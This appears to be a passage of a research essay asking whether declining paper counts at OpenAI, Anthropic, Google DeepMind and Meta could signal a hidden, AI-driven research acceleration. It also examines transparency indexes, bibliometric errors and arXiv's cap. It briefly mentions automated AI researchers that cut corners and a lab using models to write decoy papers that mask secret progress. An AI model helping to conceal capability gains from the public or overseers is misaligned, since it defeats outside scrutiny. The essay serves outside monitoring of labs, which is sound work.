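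OpenAI also described the effort in some detail. The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents, which found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The company gave different groups different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between them. But it did not explain how it had trained the model. It said only that training had begun on 28 August and was still going on, and that the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A rival lab would therefore have learned very little about how to build the system, even though mathematicians could learn from the proof.

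OpenAI said its goal was to report on its models' progress, and it revealed the capability 11 days after training began but kept the method secret. *Training AGI in Secret* had guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them.

Competition had a lot to do with the timing. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair already had a computer-checked proof for a related set of equations and wanted to write it up more elegantly, but rushed to publish once word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop". The race brought papers out sooner, but researchers also learned that a rumour is enough for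 a rival to assign thousands of agents to their problem, which gives them a good reason to say less about unfinished work.

OpenAI later said that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. The company had not published those results when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about them in late September. This need not mean secrecy, because OpenAI had set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help coordinate the release of the results.

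Some discoveries may never become conventional papers. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Anyone counting conventional papers would have missed it.

### Which way would the total go?

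Theory does not settle whether automated research would make a lab publish less or more, because a lab could speed up, become much more secretive, and still publish more than it used to. Suppose a lab makes 500 findings a year and publishes 200 of them, or 40%. If automation doubles the number of findings, the lab will publish less than before only if it releases under 20% of them. If findings increase fivefold, the share has to drop below 8%.

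The mix of a lab's publications is easier to predict than the total. Labs have the most reason to keep training methods secret, and their reasons for openness apply mainly to discoveries, safety findings and reports on what models can do. As a lab's research accelerates, papers on how to build AI systems should therefore make up a smaller share of what it publishes. An observer who counted all its publications together could easily miss the change.

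A lab's publication output might rise at first and fall later. Using AI to draft papers can increase output within weeks, whereas the advantage from keeping results secret compounds only once AI systems do a large part of the research. But managers who anticipate that advantage could restrict publication before then.

A lab that was deliberately hiding an intelligence explosion could have its models write harmless papers with little effort, and so keep its publication count wherever it liked. In 1942, to disguise their silence, the Americans would have had to take physicists away from the bomb to write harmless papers about uranium.

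## Why were labs already publishing less?

Labs began to restrict publication before their models could do much research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D work as late as February 2026. By then OpenAI had been withholding the technical details of its main models for about three years, Google had tightened its publication rules at least twice, and Meta had put its best-known research group under extra review. None of them is likely to have done this to hide a large acceleration.

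The evidence about the labs' reasons is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their reasons in public documents. Google's and Meta's publication rules are internal, and outsiders know about them mainly from employees who talked to reporters, usually anonymously.

### OpenAI: from safety to competition

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, has said he chose its name because he wanted the lab to be transparent and publish all its research (Kahn 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). OpenAI was already more guarded in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the same passage, which does not mention competitors, OpenAI also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

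In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May and the other two later that year, a process that took nine months according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By the end, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse.

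GPT-2 is probably the clearest case of a lab holding something back for safety, because OpenAI had no product to protect at the time. OpenAI delayed the model's release only temporarily and did not hold back the science. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls the worry behind the delay "misplaced", though he credits it with leading the company to its strategy of releasing models step by step.

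When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld most details of how it built the model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results, its limitations and a method for predicting its performance from much smaller models. It says that GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gives no further details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the computing power, the data or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to share more with some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

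Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily due to competition, because the company did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to matter more as models became more dangerous. In an interview with The Verge, which Fortune (2023) quotes, he also said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." OpenAI had correctly predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, but it had not given competition as a reason.

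The 98-page report counts as one paper in a tally, just like a paper that explains exactly how to build a model. A lab can therefore become much more secretive while releasing the same number of documents.

OpenAI restated its principles in April 2026. Altman lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and promises that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. The document doesn't mention publishing research, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the Charter's statement on publication. Little can be inferred from this omission because the document is short and general.

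### Anthropic and capabilities research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in the same month as the GPT-4 report, divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to make them more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" studies whether those methods work. Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

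Anthropic's examples of capabilities research include making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These are the improvements that would drive a software-only intelligence explosion. If Anthropic found one, its ordinary policy would be to say nothing, so outsiders would see no change. Similarly, GCHQ's cryptographers left no visible gap in the journals because they did not normally publish their work.

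The same document discusses the feedback loop quite openly. In 2023 Anthropic thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift", and it saw the beginnings of this in programming models that made researchers more productive. Anthropic had also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022. It used the model for safety research and began to offer it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

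The policy also suits Anthropic commercially, since the methods it withholds for safety reasons are the ones its rivals would most like to have. The safety reason may still be sincere, but an outsider cannot separate the two motives by looking at what the company publishes. A lab would provide better evidence of its motives if it withheld something dangerous but commercially worthless, or gave away something valuable because it was harmless.

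### Google's two rounds of restrictions

Google had more to lose from openness than any other lab, and had already lost some of its advantage by publishing. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work. The Washington Post reported in May that Google would publish papers only after it had turned the research into products.

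In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes the main rule, a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One of them told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

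Some of the withheld research was embarrassing but wouldn't have told competitors much about how to build a better system. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

A person close to DeepMind described the new process more favourably to the Financial Times, saying it was meant to spare researchers the frustration of working on papers that the company would never approve. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. This is compatible with what the scientists said, because a lab can publish that many while holding back the few dozen that matter most to its competitors.

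An embargo has an odd effect on output. Suppose a lab finishes 30 papers a month, 10 of them strategic, and starts to hold those 10 for six months. Its monthly output falls at once from 30 to 20. In the seventh month the first delayed papers appear, and output returns to 30. Anyone watching during those six months would see a fall of a third and 60 missing papers, although the lab's research had not changed and it would eventually release all of them. (In practice some would be out of date by then, and their authors might not bother.)

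DeepMind has since moved researchers to different work as well. In July 2026 the Financial Times described an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Within the previous year the company had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes. Researchers who change subjects usually publish less for a while, and those who move to product work may stop altogether, regardless of the rules on publication.

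### Meta's reorganisation

Meta stayed open longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, co-founded its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013, and its researchers were used to publishing freely. Meta also let anyone download its Llama models. After Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment, Meta began to rebuild its AI division.

Meta launched Meta Superintelligence Labs in June and soon split the division into four groups. Capital Brief reported that this was, by one count, Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. That autumn Meta told FAIR that its research would need an additional review before publication. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* cites two people familiar with the new rule and six who described discontent over it. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute to Meta's products and spend less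 time sharing research that might help competitors. LeCun was so bothered that in September he mused to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist.

In April 2026 the new division released its first model, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reports that it came close to the leading models on many tasks in Meta's own tests. Unlike Llama, it was proprietary, though Mark Zuckerberg promised that some future models in the family would be open, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

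Google tightened its limits on publishing after ChatGPT overtook it, and Meta did the same after Llama 4 failed. If a lab were hiding an intelligence explosion, we would expect it to go quiet just after pulling ahead. OpenAI did restrict publishing while it was ahead, in 2023. Since labs have done this both after setbacks and while leading, a new restriction is poor evidence of a lab's position in the race.

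### The economics of giving research away

A company that publishes its research lets competitors read work it paid for. Publishing also attracts scientists and customers, and outsiders test and extend the company's methods. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to competitors depends heavily on what competitors can do with the results.

The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied this trade-off in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They collected about 800,000 papers that corporate scientists published between 1980 and 2015 and traced which patents cited them. Citations in a company's own patents showed that it was using the research in its inventions, while citations in a rival's patents showed that the rival was benefiting. They found that firms produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals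 used it.

This fits the history of the AI labs fairly well. Google published the transformer when language models were a minor business, and tightened its publication rules after a competitor used the design to threaten its main business. Meta wanted to use FAIR's work in its own products and keep it from competitors. But the study measures use through patents, and rival labs can use a training method without citing it in a patent, so the study supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect is in AI.

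The economics also leaves open whether a firm that fears its rivals will keep its research secret or stop doing it. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that publications by company scientists declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. They judged changes in publication practices unlikely to be the main reason. Large firms still valued patents but were less willing to pay for the science behind them, so most of the decline probably came from firms doing less research rather than keeping it secret.

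Unlike those firms, frontier labs are spending far more on research than they used to. Secrecy may therefore explain more of any fall in their published output, though some of the new money pays for work that nobody would have written up anyway.

A lab might delay publication rather than ban it because a secret is valuable only until rivals discover it. Its value is roughly the advantage it gives each month multiplied by the number of months until then. If a training method is worth $10 million a month to a lab, and rivals would discover it after six months anyway, secrecy is worth about $60 million. After that, the lab loses little by publishing, and its researchers still get a paper. If research sped up everywhere and rivals needed only two months to find the same method, secrecy would be worth $20 million. This would weaken the incentive for secrecy that a fast-moving lab gets from its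 compounding advantage.

### What the transparency indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on how the company built its main model, including data, computing power, methods and code; 30 on the model and its release; and 36 on how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

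The index's final average for 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29 (roughly half its score), OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies covered in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025.

Unfortunately, the index also changed its questions in 2025, when 55 indicators were new, 36 were modified, and only 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and low scorers such as Elon Musk's xAI were included for the first time. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of the decline in their scores may reflect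 the missing reports.

A drop of 17 points therefore does not mean that companies disclosed 17% less. But Wan and colleagues did find some real decline in disclosure. Fewer companies described the stages and objectives of training, and some stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model, but not for its 2025 model.

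The differences between companies are more informative than the trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 on the 34 indicators about building a model, while IBM scored 34. IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about a model's training data, and it has less of a lead in AI to protect. Wan and colleagues argue that current conditions neither force nor prevent transparency, so it depends largely on each company's choices. They suspect that the biggest labs want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

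The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, similarly concludes that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. According to its summary of the research and development chapter, developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (the usual measure of a model's size), dataset sizes or training time for several of the largest systems. ComplexDiscovery notes that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code. The report is not fully independent of the Transparency Index, because it includes that index's results and some researchers worked on both.

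Meanwhile, the total number of AI publications continued to grow. Neither index counts a lab's papers, so a company could score zero for disclosing how it built its main model and still publish 300 papers on robotics, medicine and learning theory. The indexes do show that, by 2025, frontier labs normally did not disclose their training methods.

### Which motives would lower output without any acceleration?

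All of them would. They affect different work, though, and some would become stronger if a lab's research did speed up.

| Motive | Documented examples | What disappears first | Would acceleration strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | GPT-4; Google's rules; Meta's review of FAIR | Training methods and model details | Yes, if the benefits of a secret compound |
| Safety | GPT-2; Anthropic's policy | Capabilities research and powerful models | Yes, if the models become more dangerous |
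| Legal risk | Copyright lawsuits; fear of liability | Data sources and results of risk tests | Not much |
| Reputation | Unflattering comparisons at DeepMind | Results that embarrass the lab or start a quarrel | Not much |
| Reorganisation | Meta; DeepMind's AlphaFold researchers | Papers by the people who moved | Possibly, if AI takes over their work |

Competition is the best-documented motive for publishing less and the hardest to distinguish from hidden acceleration. A lab that had automated its research and wanted to protect its lead would hold back the same papers as a lab that only feared its rivals, and both could truthfully cite competition. OpenAI cited it in March 2023, when models helped researchers with programming but did little research themselves, so a lab citing competition now is very weak evidence of hidden acceleration.

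Safety may become a more important reason to publish less, as the Charter and Sutskever both predicted. A model that can find security flaws gives its developer a new reason to publish less about it, even if it contributes nothing to AI research. Automated research would tend to produce more capable models, so it could easily arrive alongside stronger safety reasons to publish less. A lab's growing caution might then be a result of faster research, even if the lab wasn't trying to hide the speedup.

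Legal risk mostly affects what companies say about their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit. Publishing the results of risk tests could also help people who later sue over harm, but companies have good commercial reasons to publish capability tests, and 12 of the 13 did so. New laws may increase disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

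Labs probably withhold fewer papers to protect their reputations than to stop rivals copying their methods, but the papers withheld for reputation may be important. For example, a lab could withhold a paper showing that its automated researchers cut corners or make serious mistakes. Such a paper would be useful evidence about AI R&D automation.

Observers are most likely to overlook reorganisation as a reason for the decline, because it reduces publication without anyone forbidding it. When a team moves from writing papers to building a product, its scientists stay on the payroll and still use the company's chips, so the number of papers per researcher falls just as it would if managers were hiding results. The effect could last for years if the move is permanent. Meta carried out several restructurings and introduced a new review process within a few months, so it is almost impossible for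 an outsider to tell how much each contributed to any later fall.

The changes of 2026 add to this problem without being clear evidence of acceleration. OpenAI issued a statement of principles that doesn't discuss publication, Meta released a proprietary model, and DeepMind reassigned well-known scientists, but none of these was a new rule about papers.

A new rule would be hard to conceal for long, because managers have to explain it to everyone whose papers it blocks. News of the review at FAIR reached the press within weeks, and seven people described DeepMind's restrictions to a single newspaper. If a lab's output falls suddenly, observers should therefore first look for reports of a new review process or a reorganisation. If there are none, the fall is harder to explain, although a lab can still keep a discovery secret under rules it introduced years ago.

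## What do counts of lab papers show, and what do they miss?

Most of the evidence that labs have become more secretive comes from employees and the labs' own statements. Counting papers should show whether the new restrictions reduced what the labs published. In the most detailed count, the labs' output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But output also fell at several universities, which had no such restrictions, so part of the fall probably comes from a flaw in the data.

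### Five companies and six universities

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies or six American universities. They wanted to know which safety problems companies study and which they neglect, so the yearly totals are a by-product.

They first searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites, so they added papers and research blog posts from the OpenAI and Anthropic sites. They excluded system cards, product promotions and blog posts that only repeated a paper.

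They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. This matters because many computer science papers have dozens of authors at several institutions. Dividing the credit reduces the total from 9,439 papers to about 5,100, of which the five companies have 1,527.

| Institution | Author-adjusted papers | Citations per paper | Citations |
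|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 72 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 11,973 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,584 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,709 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,127 |
| The six universities together | 3,578 | 22 | 78,858 |

The same paper also gives a second set of totals, 1,272 papers for the companies and 3,140 for the universities. These are labeled as all the generative AI papers, but they almost certainly exclude the safety papers, because they are lower than the totals above by 255 and 438, exactly the numbers of safety papers. Anyone who mistook the difference between the two company totals for a change over time would see a false 17% fall.

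Strauss and colleagues also plotted each institution's output by year and found some evidence of a broad decline from 2023 to 2024. Excluding Meta, Google DeepMind's output fell the most in both absolute and relative terms. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also declined noticeably. They suggest DeepMind's output fell because it may have held papers back for competitive reasons and because it was changing from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini models.

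There is good reason to set Meta's count aside. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they warn that their sample probably understates corporate research as a result. Their count puts Meta level with OpenAI, which is hard to believe because Meta's researchers had been publishing freely for a decade.

### Did universities really publish less in 2024?

It would be surprising if universities had started publishing less, because ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022 and interest in language models was growing everywhere. Universities also have little reason to hide their research, so a count that shows their output falling is itself suspect.

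For comparison, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, for *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the papers by the authors' employers.

| Year | All papers | University only | Company only | Both | Employer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 (32%) |
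| 2022 | 14,805 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 (30%) |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 (28%) |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 (29%) |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 (37%) |

Between 2023 and 2024, university papers rose by 54% and company papers by 56%. One university's output can fall while the field's grows, but it would be odd for three of the six universities in the other count to publish noticeably fewer papers while the field grew by about half.

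The last column suggests an explanation. Maganur and Kejriwal published in February 2026, when the 2025 papers were still new, and could not identify the employer for 37% of them, compared with 29% of the 2024 papers. Strauss and colleagues gathered their data in the spring of 2025, when the 2024 papers were about equally new. If information about authors' employers reaches the databases late, the most recent year will always look too low for everyone.

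Suppose a lab posts 100 papers every year, and a database lists the authors' employers for 71 of them one year and 63 the next. The database's count for the lab would fall by 11%, even though the lab posted just as many papers.

DeepMind's count fell further than the universities' did, and that difference still needs explaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the universities' count fell by 15% and DeepMind's by 40%. If the database missed the same share of everyone's papers, DeepMind's true output fell by about 29% (0.60/0.85 is roughly 0.71). But the shares probably differ, and databases seem to miss more of companies' papers. The cs.AI figures can't settle the matter either, because they put all companies together, and growth at hundreds of small firms could easily hide a fall at one large lab.

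It still seems more likely than not that DeepMind really did publish fewer papers, since Google had tightened its publication rules in early 2023, but the size of the fall is unknown. This fall, the steepest in the best available count, also came well before AI systems did much of any lab's research, so it cannot be a sign of hidden research acceleration.

### Counting people and conference papers

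An observer could track a lab's individual researchers instead of counting its papers. The physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 were well known, and someone today could list a lab's most productive researchers and check each year whether they are still publishing. If the list is short, though, a few resignations would look like a change in publication policy.

Another option is to count only papers at leading conferences, which leaves out many weak preprints because reviewers have to accept each paper. But this would miss two thirds of OpenAI's articles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *OpenAI*, a page in a tracker of private companies run from Georgetown University, reports 166 AI articles from the company between 2015 and 2025, of which 56 appeared at leading AI conferences. Large conferences also usually meet only once a year, so counting their papers is a slow way to notice a change.

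The same page shows OpenAI's AI research output falling 11% between 2020 and 2023. Its robotics papers fell by half, while its AI safety papers rose by 75%. This looks more like a change in research interests than a decision to stop publishing. However, the page counts only 18 robotics articles and 20 safety articles over the whole decade, so a handful of papers could produce either change.

### Papers and employers that the databases lose

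Strauss and colleagues found no papers listed under Anthropic's name in OpenAlex. Anthropic has posted many papers on arXiv, and OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so they were probably in the database without the company's name attached. All 62 Anthropic papers in the researchers' count came from other sources.

The Georgetown tracker has a similar gap. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* lists 9 AI articles up to 2024 and estimates that the company employs about 11 AI workers. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that one of the world's leading AI labs barely did research. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that its publication data are imperfect and late, and that the delays are worst for companies that are new or have recently begun to publish more. Several frontier labs fit that description. When a database fills such a gap, the company's output appears to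 jump, and a later return to normal could be mistaken for secrecy.

A single missing paper can also distort a lab's citation total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their dataset was missing OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions using human feedback. The paper had about 13,000 citations, and all its authors worked at OpenAI. The dataset contained an earlier version under another title, with no citations recorded. The paper count was therefore about right, but OpenAI's citation total of 17,709 should have been roughly three quarters higher.

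Even when a paper is in the database, a count can misclassify who produced it. Maganur and Kejriwal tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hand-checked papers. It classified 87% correctly from the listed affiliations, and 93% when it also had author email addresses. The remaining 7% error rate is about as large as the category that matters here, since papers written entirely by company researchers made up only 6% of the 2025 total.

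The papers with unknown employers are a bigger problem. Maganur and Kejriwal drew 50 of them from each year and looked up the authors. They found 3 company papers in the 2023 sample and 7 in the 2024 sample. When they reassigned all the unknown papers in these proportions, the growth in company papers from 2023 to 2024 rose from 56% to 105%. The whole difference comes from the four additional company papers in the 2024 sample. For 2025, the same correction cut growth from 36% to 20%.

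Dividing credit among authors can also produce a false decline. Suppose a lab contributes to 100 papers one year and supplies 60% of their authors. The next year it contributes to another 100 papers but works with larger university teams, so its share of the authors drops to 45%. Its adjusted output falls from 60 papers to 45, a 25% drop, although it contributed to as many papers as before and was arguably more open.

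Many researchers also have two employers. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution, giving preference to the eleven they track. A Princeton professor who spends one day a week at Google would therefore count as a Google author. This rule is sensible for comparing institutions, but it means Google's measured output can rise or fall when such a professor reschedules their work.

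### Blog posts, mergers and late arrivals

The main count includes research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google, Microsoft or Meta. If researchers at all five companies began publishing some of their work as blog posts instead of papers, Google's count would fall and OpenAI's would not. This could explain some of the extra fall at DeepMind.

The count excludes every company's system cards, which is understandable because they are partly product documents. But a system card can also contain experiments that would once have made two or three papers. When a company publishes such experiments in a card instead, its count falls even though it has withheld nothing.

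The count also applies its search terms unevenly across companies. It treats everything on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research pages as generative AI, but includes a Google paper only if it contains one of the chosen terms. If a Google team moved from language models to robots or weather forecasting, its papers would drop out of the count even if it published as much as before.

Mergers make it harder to define a lab. Google combined its Google Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) counted Google's publications from 2010 to 2023 separately from DeepMind's, and found that Google and Microsoft led on total papers and citations. Strauss and colleagues added Google and DeepMind together, and by their count Google published more than the other four companies combined. Joining the two counts into one series would create a jump where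 the definition changes.

Counting Google and DeepMind separately after their merger would be worse than combining them, because hundreds of researchers began to list a different affiliation on their papers. A combined count avoids this problem, but it mixes the people who build Gemini with everyone else at Google who writes about language models. If the Gemini researchers stopped publishing, papers by the others might keep the total fairly high.

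Some databases try to handle such changes by grouping each company with its subsidiaries. In *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, Poleg uses OpenAlex's groups to rank companies by number of AI articles, and finds Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft at the top. Poleg cautions that OpenAlex may revise affiliations and the relations between institutions. Such revisions can change the counts for past years, so 2023 figures downloaded in 2024 might differ from those downloaded in 2026. Rebuilding the whole series from one download is safer than adding each new year to an old spreadsheet.

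Paper counts can lag behind a lab's actual publishing. When Strauss and colleagues found a preprint and a published version of the same paper, they generally kept the published one. A paper that a lab posted in October 2023 and a journal printed in May 2024 may therefore count towards 2024, and a rise in output one autumn can appear in the next year's total. Indexing adds a further delay. The Georgetown tracker's total for OpenAI runs to 2025, for example, but its growth figure stops at 2023. Counts are therefore least complete for the newest months, which matter most to someone looking for a sudden change in a lab.

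### What if only the important papers disappear?

A count weights every paper equally, so if Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, its total for that year would have been only one paper lower.

Counting citations is the usual remedy, and it shows that the number of papers has little to do with influence. Strauss and colleagues count 878 papers and 17,030 citations for Carnegie Mellon, the most prolific of the six universities. OpenAI's 64 papers have slightly more citations, even though the count omits one of its most cited papers. Strauss and colleagues also estimate that a company paper is several times more likely than a university paper on a similar topic to be among the most cited 1%. The public could therefore lose more from ten missing OpenAI papers than from a hundred missing university papers.

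Citations take years to accumulate, and other researchers can't cite a paper that a lab never released. A fall in citations to a lab's recent work might mean that the lab withheld its best papers or had no good ideas, or only that the work is recent.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen listed the innovations behind the ten largest language models that developers had publicly documented, and asked which company each innovation came from. This measures importance more directly, because builders of large models had used the ideas. The method would work less well now that developers no longer describe how they build their largest models, because outsiders cannot tell which published ideas those models use, let alone which unpublished ones.

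Sorting papers by topic may be more practical, since automation should shrink the share of papers on how to build AI systems. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly focused on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as intended). Safety papers made up 16% of the companies' author-adjusted output and 12% of the universities'. The mix was therefore already shifting roughly as predicted before AI could do much research, so a further shift would be weaker evidence of automation. The categories also overlap, because some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, make models more useful to customers.

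### Two papers a month

A new arXiv submission limit also complicates counts of papers from autumn 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October arXiv would accept only two new papers a month from each submitter, in every field. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv's staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 requests for help.

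The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. AI labs can do the same, and most of their researchers don't submit three papers in a month anyway. The limit would mainly affect a lab that relied on a few people to upload everyone's work.

Suppose six people at a lab each submit four papers a month. Under the cap they can submit only 12 in total, so the lab's monthly output falls from 24 to 12. Once six more people share the uploading, it returns to 24. If still more people help, it may exceed 24 for a month or two as the delayed papers come out. On a chart, this would look like a short embargo.

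闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that rejected papers also count toward the allowance. Authors therefore have a reason to save their two submissions for their best work, and to put the rest on a company blog or leave it unpublished. One of arXiv's complaints was about "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several thin papers. If the cap leads a team to publish a study as one paper instead of three, its count falls by two thirds while readers learn just as much.

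So far the total has not fallen under the cap. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Nobody knows how many it would have received without the cap. The total also covers physics, mathematics and other fields, so it could rise while a particular lab's submissions fell.

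The surge that led to the cap may distort comparisons more than the cap itself does. A lab with steady output can appear to publish much less if we divide its count by all the papers on arXiv, a natural way to correct for problems with a database. For example, 100 papers made up about 0.5% of the total in September 2024 but only 0.25% in September 2026, because other people wrote more, many of them with AI.

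Dividing by the number of AI papers alone is no safer, because estimates of its growth differ widely. 闻乐 reports that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while Maganur and Kejriwal's count for the same category rose by 36% from 2024 to 2025. The two probably measured different things, since otherwise submissions would have had to more than quadruple in the following year. An arXiv paper has one main category and can have several others, and a count of every paper tagged cs.AI starts from a much larger base than a count of only those with cs.AI as their main category.

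arXiv had changed its rules before. It had already tightened its treatment of computer science review papers, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view. The Decoder notes that neither was ever an official content type, but moderators used to accept them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected. Labs do write position papers, particularly on safety and policy, so a count that includes them could dip for this reason alone.

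An observer can avoid some of these problems by also counting the papers on each lab's own website, where arXiv's rules don't apply. If a lab's count on arXiv drops in October 2026 but the count on its website doesn't, the cap is the most likely cause. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to do about AI-assisted authors, so the rules may well change again before anyone has a full year of data collected under the same rules.

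## Are code and model releases a clearer signal than papers?

Code and model releases are easier to count than papers, but no easier to interpret. A company releases a model's weights on a known date and under its own name, which avoids most of the database errors that affect paper counts. But each lab releases the weights of very few models, and its decisions usually depend on customers, rivals or regulators. Labs release code more often, but research code mostly accompanies papers, so less of it comes out when labs publish fewer papers.

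### Four kinds of release

Research code can disclose more than the paper it accompanies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication study in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, but only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, but the result is plausible because code often contains details that researchers leave out of the text. A paper's authors usually decide whether to release its code, if their employer lets them. A lab that holds back a paper normally holds back its code too, so a fall in both is a single piece of evidence.

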